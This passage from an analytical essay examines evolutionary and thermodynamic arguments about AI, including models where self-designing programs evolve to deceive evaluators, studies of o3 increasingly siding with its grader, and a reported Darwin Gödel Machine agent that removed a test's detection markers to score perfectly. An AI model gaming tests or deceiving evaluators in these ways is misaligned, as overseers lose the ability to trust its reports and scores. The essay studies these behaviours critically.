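Let zₙ be the value of some trait in type n, such as body length, and let z′ₙ be its average value among that type's offspring. The population's average was Σ xₙzₙ and is now Σ sₙz′ₙ. Subtracting the old average from the new one, and adding and subtracting Σ sₙzₙ, gives

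Δz̄ = Σ (sₙ − xₙ)zₙ + Σ sₙ(z′ₙ − zₙ)

Substituting the formula for sₙ into the first sum turns it into a covariance, which measures how strongly fitness and the trait vary together. The result is the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(f, z) / ⟨f⟩ + Σ sₙ(z′ₙ − zₙ)

The first term is the effect of selection. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait reproduce faster. The second term is the average difference between offspring and their parents.

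Fisher's theorem is a special case. Let the trait be fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, and if offspring always match their parents the second term disappears, which leaves

Δ⟨f⟩ = Var(f) / ⟨f⟩

A variance is never negative, so average fitness can't fall. It goes on rising until only the fittest of the original types is left.

A simple example has two types in equal shares, with fitness 1 and 2. Average fitness is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so if offspring match their parents, the average rises by 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17. Suppose instead that half of the fitter type's offspring revert to the less fit type. Selection still contributes 0.17. But two-thirds of the new generation have parents of the fitter type, and the average fitness of these offspring is 1.5, compared with 2 for their parents. The second term is therefore ⅔ × (1.5 − 2), or about −0.33.

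| | At the start | Next generation, offspring match parents | Next generation, half of the fitter type's offspring revert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with fitness 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Share with fitness 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Average fitness | 1.5 | 1.67 | 1.33 |

If the reversion continues at the same rate, the average drops to 1.25, then to 1.2, and approaches 1, even though selection favours the fitter type in every generation.

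In nature, too, a type with very high fitness may lose to a less fit one when mutations are frequent and most of them ruin the first type but hardly affect the second. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

Hendrycks cites the Price equation as evidence that Darwinian principles apply outside biology, and Fisher's theorem as a reason to expect variety among AI agents. He is right that the equation isn't specific to genes. But, like Frank's formula, it only divides a change into parts and can't predict the direction in which AI systems will change. Fisher's theorem does predict a direction, but only when the Price equation's second term is zero or small, and an AI that redesigns itself could make that term very large.

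### Programs that design their successors

Harris tries to deal with that large second term by using a tree of possible programs. The number of different programs that fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, and a self-designing AI could jump to almost any of them. People control only a program's fitness, meaning the computing power they give its descendants, while the program determines which successors are likely. If each program can design only one successor, there are no alternatives to select from, so the designs alone determine how fitness changes.

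When there are several branches, a program's own fitness may still be a poor guide to its long-term success. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation A has twice as many descendants as B, but after three B leads by 2.25 to 2, and its lead keeps growing. Harris calls a line's long-run growth rate per generation its lineage exponent, and proves that a line with a lower exponent than the whole population's will shrink to a negligible share of it.

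The "locking" condition makes fitness rise because a locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever clones itself. Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and at least a tenth of every program's offspring are locked copies. Locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 multiply by more than 1.9 in each generation. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less grow more slowly. So do fitter unlocked programs, because at most nine tenths of their offspring are unlocked, so their unlocked line multiplies by at most 2 × 0.9, or 1.8. The locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 therefore take over the population. The same reasoning works for any threshold between 1.8 and 2, so average fitness approaches 2.

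The drawback of this guarantee is that nearly every program ends up as a locked copy, so self-design almost stops. The proof also requires the upper limit on fitness. Without one, each new fittest program can outnumber all earlier programs while most of its own successors are useless, so a large share of failures may keep reappearing. Under the weaker condition that each program has some chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness can rise and fall forever.

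Harris then considers what happens if programs can fool their human evaluators. He assumes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving evaluators, and that programs pass on the two independently. With locking and an upper limit, the population approaches the maximum total fitness, which requires both parts to be at their maximum, so evolution maximises deception along with capability.

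No program in this model needs to start with a selfish aim. Evaluators only have to give slightly more computing power to programs that seem better than they are. Harris's result therefore avoids Boudry and Friederich's objection that deception presupposes selfishness. Their other objection still stands, because developers might notice the trend and select against it. The result also depends on treating capability and deception as independent. If deception used computing power that a program needed for real work, capability and deception might not reach their maximum together.

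Harris suggests allocating computing power based on objective, automated tests, which would remove the reward for fooling people. He accepts that programs might still exploit flaws in the tests. Safety also requires more than a high average, since one bad program might cause a catastrophe even if almost all the others were excellent.

Harris describes the model as extremely simplified. Its programs can't communicate, form coalitions, respond to human behaviour or change how they design successors in response to what their rivals do, and two lines of descent can't merge. The lack of merging matters in practice because developers already combine models, and Müller and colleagues treat such mergers as part of AI's genetic material. Even so, Harris meets the requirement for a serious transfer from biology by proving how much of Fisher's result holds without the assumption that fails for AI.

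### Evolution with learning and search

Harris treats the way a program searches for successors as fixed. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, ask how much faster a population adapts if its members can learn and can decide how much to search. In their model, each individual chooses one of two actions. The environment is in one of two states each generation, and only individuals whose action suits the state reproduce. If one state occurs 60 per cent of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 60 per cent of its members choose the matching action. A lineage whose members all chose the same action would die out the first time that action didn't suit the state.

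Lo and Zhao then changed the probability of one state from 40 to 60 per cent. One individual in 10,000 behaved in the way that was now best, and the rest behaved in the way that had been best before. They ran simulations to find how many generations it took for the growth lost through poor behaviour to fall to 1 per cent of its initial level.

| Type of evolution | How the population adapts | Generations needed |
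|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Behaviour is fixed, and the better-adapted lineage spreads | 145 |
| Lamarckian | The other lineage also closes a tenth of its remaining gap in each generation and passes on the improvement | 22 |
| Agent-directed | Before learning, it also tries a random variant that closes up to half of the gap | 6.2 |

With ten variants in each generation, agent-directed evolution took 3.9 generations. These figures come from parameters that Lo and Zhao chose, not from measurements of real AI. If individuals closed less than about 8 per cent of the gap in each generation, Darwinian evolution would be faster in the long run than Lamarckian evolution. But the model supports Boudry and Friederich's view that blind selection is a poor picture of how AI will change. When individuals can learn, selection has less and less effect as the two lineages become more alike.

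Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The agents then approach that target as quickly as they would have approached the right one, and trying more variants only gets them there sooner. They cite a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and keep the changes that score well. One agent was supposed to stop claiming to have used tools that it hadn't used. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect such claims. The same could happen with the automated tests that Harris recommends.

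In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the mistake, because the lineage with the right behaviour reproduces faster. This is almost the reverse of Hendrycks's view that selection corrupts AI. They differ because Lo and Zhao assume that the behaviour that reproduces fastest is the one people want, whereas Hendrycks expects it not to be.

### Could humans and AI become one evolutionary individual?

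Szathmáry has warned that evolvable AI could bring a new "major transition" in evolution, in which AI replaces or dominates humans. Biologists use this term for events in which things that once reproduced separately became parts of a larger individual. For example, ancient microbes merged to form the complex cells of animals and plants, and single cells later formed many-celled bodies. Rainey asks whether humans and AI could combine in this way.

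He requires that variation, heredity and differences in reproduction all apply to the combination of human and AI, so that selection acts on the pair as a unit. Depending on a tool is not enough. People have long depended on language, and it has changed how they evolve, but it has not formed a new individual with them. Part of an individual can also begin to evolve separately. Some cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils pass from one animal to another and have become independent lineages that harm their hosts.

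*Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes three routes. In the first, large AI systems persist without reproducing and change the conditions under which humans evolve. Rainey thinks today's language models broadly fit this description, but this route produces no new individual because the combination of humans and AI never reproduces. In the second, AI systems form lineages of their own and enter partnerships with humans, as the ancient microbes did with each other. In the third, parents pass AI systems on to their children as a normal part of growing up.

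Rainey's earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, called such a transition "imminently realizable". It would only require AI devices that learn from their owners and affect how many children those owners have, and parents who copy the contents of their devices to their children's. The copying would be easy, but it is harder to see how the inherited contents could keep affecting reproduction for long enough, because a human generation lasts decades and people replace their AI systems every few years. Selection could act on the human and AI as a pair only if something in the parents' AI survived all those replacements and still affected how many children their descendants had.

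## Does human evolution show how training shapes an AI's goals?

We might learn something about AI from evolution even if AI systems never reproduce. The squirrel argument compares natural selection with the training of a single network, so it doesn't depend on AI systems meeting Lewontin's conditions. Most writers now make the same argument about people, who use contraception even though selection favoured genes whose carriers left more descendants.

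Writers draw conclusions of very different strength from this comparison, and the facts about humans can't support them all equally well.

### From a possibility to a forecast

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gave the argument its technical vocabulary. A *base optimiser* is a process, such as gradient descent, that searches for a system that scores well on a *base objective*. Sometimes that system is itself an optimiser, which searches for ways to achieve its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective the *mesa-objective*, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".

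In Hubinger and colleagues' example, evolution is the base optimiser. It selects, roughly, for inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on genes directly or through relatives. Brains are mesa-optimisers, and the behaviour they produce is "not necessarily aligned with evolution". Hubinger and colleagues don't claim that everything selection produces has goals, since most organisms, such as plants, aren't trying to achieve anything. They infer only that if a trained network turns out to be an optimiser, its behaviour will depend on its mesa-objective, which may differ from the base objective.

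Yudkowsky and Soares infer much more. Chapter four of their 2025 book is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", and Lawfare's review quotes their warning that nobody can grow a well-behaved AI "just by training it to be nice and hoping". *Why does gradient descent matter?*, on the book's website, describes the product of training as "a mostly-working answer" that a simple optimiser happened to find while adjusting a hundred billion numbers. On this basis, they predict that a superhuman AI would have strange desires and that human extinction would result.

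Economist Robin Hanson's review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, attributes to the book the intermediate claim that one can predict little about what a mind will want in new conditions from knowing that natural selection or training produced it. For example, nobody could easily have predicted that humans would like ice cream or that peacocks would like giant tails. But unpredictable wants need not be harmful, so an argument from Hanson's version to extinction needs a further premise about how many of the possible wants would be bad for people.

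### The comparison, row by row

Hesse's two columns make it easier to see where the argument is open to attack.

| | Human evolution (source) | Training a network (target) | Does the row hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | Genes that help their carriers reproduce become more common | Parameter changes that improve the score persist | Yes |
| Known similarity | Selection acts on desires only through behaviour | Scoring usually acts on outputs, not on inner workings | Mostly |
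| Known similarity | Conditions later changed, with cheap sugar and contraception | Users give the AI tasks unlike those in training | Yes, though developers can train it again |
| Known difference | Selection changes a genome, which builds a brain that then learns | Gradient descent changes the network itself | Yes, and it may be critical |
| Known difference | Nobody checked or corrected the results | Developers test, inspect and retrain | Yes, but its value is in dispute |
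| Inferred similarity | Adults want things other than passing on their genes | A capable AI wants things other than its training objective | Some critics reject even the human half |

Hesse required a causal link, within the human column, between the known features and the inferred one. Defenders of the argument have a good candidate. On the savannah, a person who just liked sweet food and a person who ate it to have more children would have eaten much the same things, so selection could not favour the second over the first. The two would have behaved differently once sugar was cheap, but by then people already had the simpler desire. This explanation is not specific to genes and could apply to any process that scores behaviour alone.

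Critics argue instead that a genome could never have specified a desire for descendants. If they are right, the human result came from a limitation that gradient descent doesn't share, and the difference in the fourth row is critical in Bartha's sense.

### Genomes, brains and networks

Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, treats evolution as an outer search over genomes. Each genome sets up an inner learner, a brain, which learns for one lifetime and then dies. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, another posting of Pope's essay, describes an outer process that gives the inner learners "billions of times more optimization power" and then deletes each one. Human abilities increased sharply when people got around this waste by passing on knowledge through culture.

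Pope thinks human history gives no reason to expect a "sharp left turn", a predicted sudden leap in AI ability, because AI developers already put their computing power into one long training run instead of millions of short ones. His distinction also bears on goals. If a training run corresponds to a lifetime, we need to explain how a person comes to want ice cream. The person wants it mostly because they ate some and found it rewarding, and the genome supplied only the reward system.

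The human genome is too small to set the strength of each connection between neurons in the brain. It holds 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits, while a common estimate puts the number of these connections, called synapses, at about 100 trillion. Even if the whole genome did nothing but describe the brain, it would have one bit for about every 17,000 synapses. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, by contrast, fill about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a thousand times as much as the genome.

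*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, bases an objection on this difference. To succeed, evolution would have needed a genome that reliably produces adults who want something highly abstract, whatever their environment, and the essayist considers this plainly impossible. If so, evolution's failure is very weak evidence about whether people who train the "brain" directly can give it the goals they want. It would be better evidence that developers can't give an AI the right goals by choosing only its architecture and a few training settings, but nobody is trying to do that.

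The objection removes one reason to expect unintended goals in AI, but it doesn't refute the defenders' explanation. A network can represent the goal its developers intend, along with a great many others that would produce the same outputs during training. Having more parameters doesn't determine which of these goals gradient descent produces.

Steven Byrnes, who uses neuroscience to study AI safety, also prefers to compare training with learning within a lifetime, but his conclusion is less comforting than Pope's. He imagines a designer called Ev, who wants to make humans who will leave many descendants. She gives them a powerful way of learning and some sensible built-in rewards, such as pain for injuries and pleasure from sugar when they are hungry. She tests her humans on the savannah, fixes a few faults and leaves them alone for 100,000 years. When she comes back, some care intensely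 about the position of Jupiter or the exact design of a tattoo. Others take Ozempic because they dislike the appetite she gave them.

In Byrnes's version, the AI developers correspond to Ev, not to natural selection, so the genome's small size no longer undermines the comparison. People still end up with desires that Ev would have struggled to predict. The story assumes that Ev never intervenes again, but Byrnes thinks future AI systems may well act for long periods without detailed human approval.

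Some people dispute that training resembles a lifetime. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, points out that networks, unlike people, have separate phases of training and use, and that developers train them on an entire internet's worth of text. Some defenders of the original analogy therefore compare gradient descent to evolution, and a lifetime to what a model learns during a single conversation, when its parameters stay fixed. Charlie Steiner, in a 2023 answer to the LessWrong question *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, adds that future systems may learn how to learn to a much greater extent, and that evolution might be the better comparison for those systems.

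We can't settle this question by calling a process "learning" or "evolution", because biologists apply both words to the same process. *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection* (McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues, 2026) uses the mathematics of machine learning to analyse selection as a way of gaining information about an environment, and checks the results against experiments on the bacterium *E. coli*. The argument about goals depends on what the process adjusts and whether it distinguishes an intended goal from a substitute.

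### Did selection fail with humans?

Jacob Cannell, another writer on LessWrong, disputes the human half of the table's last row. He measures humans' alignment with evolution by the success of the species, which now numbers more than eight billion. The growth of human intelligence could have led to extinction, for instance if people had decided to stop having children, but it didn't. Cannell argues that if the analogy holds, we should expect a slightly misaligned AI that leaves humanity far better off.

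*The Evolution Argument Sucks* agrees that humans are roughly aligned with selection, because it takes the "genes" that selection favours to be heritable traits rather than copies of a molecule. Organisms could easily carry extra copies of their DNA in every cell, but they generally don't. Most people want a future that contains people much like themselves, which the essay counts as wanting their genes to spread. Yudkowsky and Soares use the sweetener sucralose to show how far human tastes have strayed, but *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that obesity harms fertility, so a sweetener without calories may bring people closer to what selection favours.

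One commenter on the LessWrong essay replies that humans produce children at a rate far above chance but far below the maximum, and that whether to call this "aligned" depends on interpretation. That seems right. If an AI pursued its intended goal to a similar degree, its developer might be delighted or horrified, depending on what else the AI did.

The analogy behind Cannell's optimistic conclusion also has a critical flaw. Every additional human carries human genes, so whatever made people prosper also spread their genes, even when people wanted something other than that. An AI, however, could prosper without any people. The size of the human population is therefore a fair objection to calling evolution a failure, but a poor reason to expect that an AI with unintended goals would be good for us.

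### Breeders who check their work

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, written in answer to the 2025 book, argues that training a model for a particular task resembles breeding more than natural selection. Boudry and Friederich also preferred this comparison. AI developers can do more than breeders, since they can test a model in thousands of invented situations, look at its internal activity and retrain it.

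Some evidence suggests this works. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes a study in which researchers added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and fairness to a model's usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, including tests of deception, flattery and cheating. Training on health data alone improved results outside health, and the model also became harder to push towards harmful behaviour.

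These results are hard to reconcile with the view that developers will get bizarre preferences whatever they train for. They don't refute it, because benchmarks also score outward behaviour, and a model that had learned to do whatever evaluators approve of would pass them too. Müller and colleagues made the same complaint about breeding in general.

### What one case can prove

Many defenders say they meant only to refute the assumption that training a system for something produces a system that wants it, and that critics have misunderstood this. A single counterexample, even an unusual one, is enough for that. One answer in *Natural selection vs gradient descent* makes the modest claim that a model trained on a reward won't necessarily aim to maximise that reward, or even know what it is. The answer adds that other examples would work just as well.

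*The Evolution Argument Sucks* fully accepts this weak form. A commenter there restates it without biology: if a system has a vast number of adjustable parts, a good score doesn't reveal how the system achieves it, and therefore doesn't reveal how the system will behave in untested conditions. Some defenders think the analogy is useful because it draws attention to this fact about training, after which people can stop thinking about evolution.

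But the weak form can't support the forecast in the 2025 book, because one case shows that something can happen but not how often it will. That is why *Review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the step from evolution to AI preferences "barely justified", and why *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises the book for offering parables and analogies in place of evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the behaviour of current chatbots, and their website lists the differences between gradient descent and natural selection among the questions that chapter four covers. But those points must be judged on evidence about AI.

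### What training experiments add

The LessWrong essayist argues that the analogy with evolution may have had some value in 2005 but no longer does, because people can now observe how trained systems behave. The essayist compares this to estimating war casualties. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, which is a reasonable starting point for a guess about the next war, but it would be absurd to estimate the casualties in Ukraine that way when direct evidence exists.

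In the standard early example, from 2022, trainers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right instead (described in Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). This showed that training can instil the wrong goal in a machine, so people making the weak form of the argument no longer needed to use humans as their example.

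More recent work concerns reward hacking, in which a language model cheats on its tests to get a high score. Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 research by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, who found that training a model on open cheating made it behave worse on unrelated prompts. Developers can partly prevent this with "inoculation prompting", which narrows the gap between what the model is told to do and what it is rewarded for doing.

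Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know whether a model is trying to do what its developers intend or what is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. The two motives produce identical behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

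They ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run meant to improve its capabilities, which included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
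| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while its response to beliefs about other people's preferences changed comparatively little. Training a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

This is much better evidence of unintended goals than anything in human history, because the experimenters changed one belief and measured the result. But it doesn't fit the analogy very well. Humans acquired a collection of substitutes for the goal that selection favoured, whereas the late version of o3 paid more attention to the grader's approval, which is what its training selected for. Its closest human counterpart would be someone who studies genetics in order to leave as many descendants as possible,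 and evolution produced hardly anyone like that. The analogy correctly implies that developers may not get what they intended, but in this case it was wrong about what they would get instead. Højmark and colleagues' test can't show whether o3 sought approval for its own sake or only as a means to some other end.

### Equations for the spread of traits

Other researchers have borrowed from evolutionary biology in a different way, by taking its equations. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat every possible pair of a prompt and an answer as a member of a population. A training step makes some answers more likely and others less so. Let ω be an answer's new probability divided by its old one, and let s be its score for some trait, such as flattery. If the trait of a given answer doesn't change, the average level T of the trait changes by

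ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

This is the Price equation without its second term. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering, and a training step makes each of those 1.2 times as likely and each of the others 0.8 times as likely. The share of flattering answers rises from 0.5 to 0.6. This increase of 0.1 equals the covariance between whether an answer is flattering and the factor by which its probability is multiplied. The share can rise this way even if flattery is not one of the reward criteria, as long as flattering answers happened to score well.

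To test this, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a hint from a user, which was right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. When the researchers later gave the models only wrong hints, those whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every one. With four options to choose from, such training hints were far better than guessing, so copying them was an easy way to earn rewards. The copying resembles the human sweet tooth, but here researchers can measure each step of how it develops.

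Soubki and colleagues introduce their idea with the long-tailed widowbird, whose tail they treat as a trait that accompanies fitness without causing it. The example is doubtful, because males with artificially lengthened tails won more mates in the experiment they cite. This doesn't affect their result, because the derivation doesn't rely on the example. But like Price's original equation, theirs can't predict a change, because calculating ω requires the model from after the training step.

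*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) goes further towards prediction, taking "inspiration from population genetics". In its model, a behaviour's gain from each batch of training is proportional to

(share of attempts that show the behaviour) × (average advantage of those attempts)

where the advantage is how well an attempt scores relative to the model's other attempts. A rare behaviour therefore spreads slowly at first even if it scores well. The Beam researchers measured a related quantity, the spread of rewards among a model's attempts, before reinforcement learning began. After fitting one constant on a single run, they predicted the gains in each component of the reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains.

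Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces a framework named Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test the qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject. Soubki and colleagues and the Beam report borrow from biology explicitly, but the biological terms "trait" and "selection" may be only labels here.

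Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result in a toy model, where reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is diverse enough. This may explain why the coin agent and o3 went wrong in different ways. Running to the right works in one game, but a model trained on thousands of different tasks needs a strategy that works in all of them, such as figuring out what the grader rewards.

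### What is left for the analogy

None of these experiments involved a superhuman AI, so predicting what one would value still requires extrapolation. The available trends are mixed. Reward-seeking grew as o3's training continued, but *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports figures from Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, in which larger models scored lower on an automated measure of misalignment, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warned that models' growing awareness of being tested makes these scores harder to interpret. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists as an open question whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default.

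Human evolution provides very little evidence for either side of that question. It gave researchers a useful reason to look for unintended goals in trained systems, and they have found some. It would support the forecast in the 2025 book only if someone showed that people's stray desires came from selection on behaviour and not from the limits of the genome. Nobody can rerun human evolution with a larger genome to find out, but developers can change one feature of a training run and see which goals result.

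## What can entropy tell us about AI?

Scientists use the word "entropy" for at least three quantities, and the second law of thermodynamics applies to only some of them. This matters because some writers hope to use the law to predict an AI's goals without running any experiments. The law holds for steam engines, stars and bacteria alike, so a version of it for AI would support a much stronger argument than a comparison with an animal such as a squirrel.

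### Three quantities with one name

The physicist Rudolf Clausius defined the original entropy in the nineteenth century, using only heat and temperature. Suppose a body passes from state A to state B so gently that the process could run backwards at any point. Its entropy then changes by

S(B) − S(A) = ∫ dQ/T

where dQ is a small amount of heat entering the body and T is its absolute temperature. People often describe entropy as disorder, but Frigg and Werndl (2011), in *Entropy*, point out that disorder has no place in this definition.

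Ludwig Boltzmann counted microscopic arrangements instead. If W arrangements of a gas's molecules all look the same on the large scale, the entropy is

S = k ln W

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. J. Willard Gibbs allowed the arrangements to have different probabilities pᵢ, which gives S = −k Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. If all W arrangements are equally likely, this reduces to k ln W.

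Shannon's entropy has the same form without the constant:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time has 0.47 bits.

The three definitions agree for a simple gas. Suppose N molecules, too sparse to affect one another, slowly expand to twice their volume at constant temperature T. They do work of NkT ln 2 on a piston and absorb the same amount of heat, so Clausius's formula gives an entropy rise of Nk ln 2. By Boltzmann's count, each molecule has twice as many places to be, so W grows by a factor of 2^N and the entropy again rises by Nk ln 2. In Shannon's terms, locating each molecule as precisely as before takes one more bit, to specify which half of the box it is in. Multiplying these N extra bits by k ln 2 also gives Nk ln 2.

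| | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Clausius | S(B) − S(A) = ∫ dQ/T | Heat entering a body, at a given temperature |
| Boltzmann | S = k ln W | Microscopic arrangements that look alike |
| Gibbs | S = −k Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | The probabilities of those arrangements |
| Shannon | H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ | The probabilities of anything at all |

Because of this agreement, physicists can express a measured entropy in bits. *What is entropy* (2024) sets out to explain why hydrogen gas at room temperature and pressure has about 23 bits of unknown information per molecule. But Frigg and Werndl call it an open question whether one of Boltzmann's versions of entropy still matches Clausius's when the particles interact. And Shannon's formula gives a physical entropy only when its probabilities concern physical arrangements. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy at any temperature, so that entropy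 isn't a measure of heat.

### The second law and its condition

Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. An isolated system exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings. Boltzmann explained the law statistically, which allows for very rare exceptions. On the usual assumptions, the chance of seeing a system's entropy fall by an amount ΔS is at most e^(−ΔS/k). The chance that a gas of just 100 molecules will gather in one half of its box is about one in 10³⁰.

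Entropy often falls in systems that are not isolated. A refrigerator lowers the entropy of the food inside it and raises the entropy of the kitchen by more. A computer isn't isolated either, since it takes in electricity and gives off heat, so the second law doesn't require its internal arrangement to become more disordered.

### The cost of erasing a bit

Computers are physical objects, so thermodynamics applies to them literally. In 1961, Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that resetting a bit to 0, whether it was 0 or 1 before, must release a minimum amount of heat.

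The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy* explains this with a box that contains a single molecule and has a partition down the middle. The molecule stands for 0 if it is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. To reset the bit, an operator removes the partition, then slowly pushes it in from the far right until it reaches the middle, which leaves the molecule on the left. The molecule resists with a pressure of kT/V, where V is the volume it has left, so halving the volume takes work of

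∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

and all of that work becomes heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the cost is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Philosophers still argue about how to prove the principle in general, but nobody needs an analogy to apply it to a memory chip, which has a temperature and stores its bits in physical states.

Current hardware is far from this limit. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), Nvidia's H100 chip performs up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations on 16-bit numbers per joule, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If each operation erased 16 bits, Landauer's minimum would be about 15 million times smaller. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates more cautiously that chips could become about 100 times more efficient within the current paradigm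 and about a million times more efficient near Landauer's limit. At 40 per cent a year, those gains would take roughly 14 and 41 years.

That limit applies only to operations that lose information. *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2003) distinguishes these from logically reversible operations, whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. In principle, a computer that used only reversible operations could avoid the limit.

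Sceptics about superintelligence would like a stronger limit. *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025) compares claims about superintelligence to claims about perpetual motion, which the second law of thermodynamics rules out, and looks for a principle that would rule out the claims about superintelligence too. Landauer's principle can't do that, because it limits how many bits a computer can erase per joule, and a better algorithm may solve the same problem with far fewer erasures.

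### Do an AI's values decay?

Fadli (2025), in *The Second Law of Intelligence*, claims to have found a second law for AI values. He imagines a list of goals that an AI might pursue, gives each a probability p(gᵢ) inferred from its behaviour, and defines "ethical entropy" as

S = −Σ p(gᵢ) ln p(gᵢ)

This is Shannon's formula with a natural logarithm, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Fadli describes S as a measure of how far the AI has diverged from its intended goals, and says it rises unless developers keep doing "alignment work", much as a refrigerator needs power to stay cold.

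But S measures how widely the probability is spread over goals, and the formula doesn't include which goal anyone intended.

| AI system | Ethical entropy |
|---|---|
| Always pursues one harmful goal | 0 |
| Pursues the intended goal 90% of the time and one other goal 10% | 0.33 |
| Divides its time equally between two goals, both acceptable | 0.69 |

Fadli notes that zero entropy means perfect alignment only if the single goal is the intended one. This qualification removes the link between entropy and danger, because a system that consistently pursues one harmful goal also has zero entropy. Treating entropy as a measure of danger changes the term's meaning in the way Shannon warned borrowers about.

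The law is also false as stated. Fadli says he has proved that S never falls in a network trained by gradient descent without corrective feedback, partly because random noise in training always adds to entropy on average. But if an AI starts with equal probabilities for all n goals, its entropy is ln n, the maximum, so any random change to the probabilities must lower it. Training can also lower entropy by concentrating an AI on one unintended goal. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, o3's behaviour became more predictable as it came to care more about its grader.

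Fadli wrote an equation in which entropy rises at one rate and alignment work reduces it at another, chose values for the rates, and calculated the result by computer. He reports strong confirmation from these simulations of a model with 7 billion parameters, but they contained no language model. Entropy rose from 0.32 to 1.69 nats without alignment work and fell to zero with plenty of it. The p-value he reports, 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, shows only that two settings of his equation give different results.

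A follow-up, *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (Fadli, 2025), does report measurements. Fadli trained a classifier to sort models' responses into five categories of behaviour and calculated the entropy of the labels. It averaged 0.70 nats for less-aligned versions of four well-known models and 0.12 for versions tuned to follow instructions. This suggests that tuning makes behaviour more uniform, which is plausible. The evidence for a steady upward drift is much weaker. Fadli reports a rise of 0.013 nats per step in runs of over 1,000 steps, which would add up to more than 13 nats, but the entropy of five categories can't exceed ln 5, or 1.61. At that rate, entropy would rise from zero to the reported final average in 54 steps.

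Other proposed laws are hard to reconcile with Fadli's. *Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* (2026) proposes that entropy grows exponentially in systems of AI agents, while Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, describe loss of entropy as the universal way intelligent systems fail. Without an agreed definition of the states and their probabilities, nobody can say which law is right, or even whether they conflict. An AI's values may well drift, but a researcher can check this directly by measuring how often it behaves badly each month.

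### Does physics favour intelligence?

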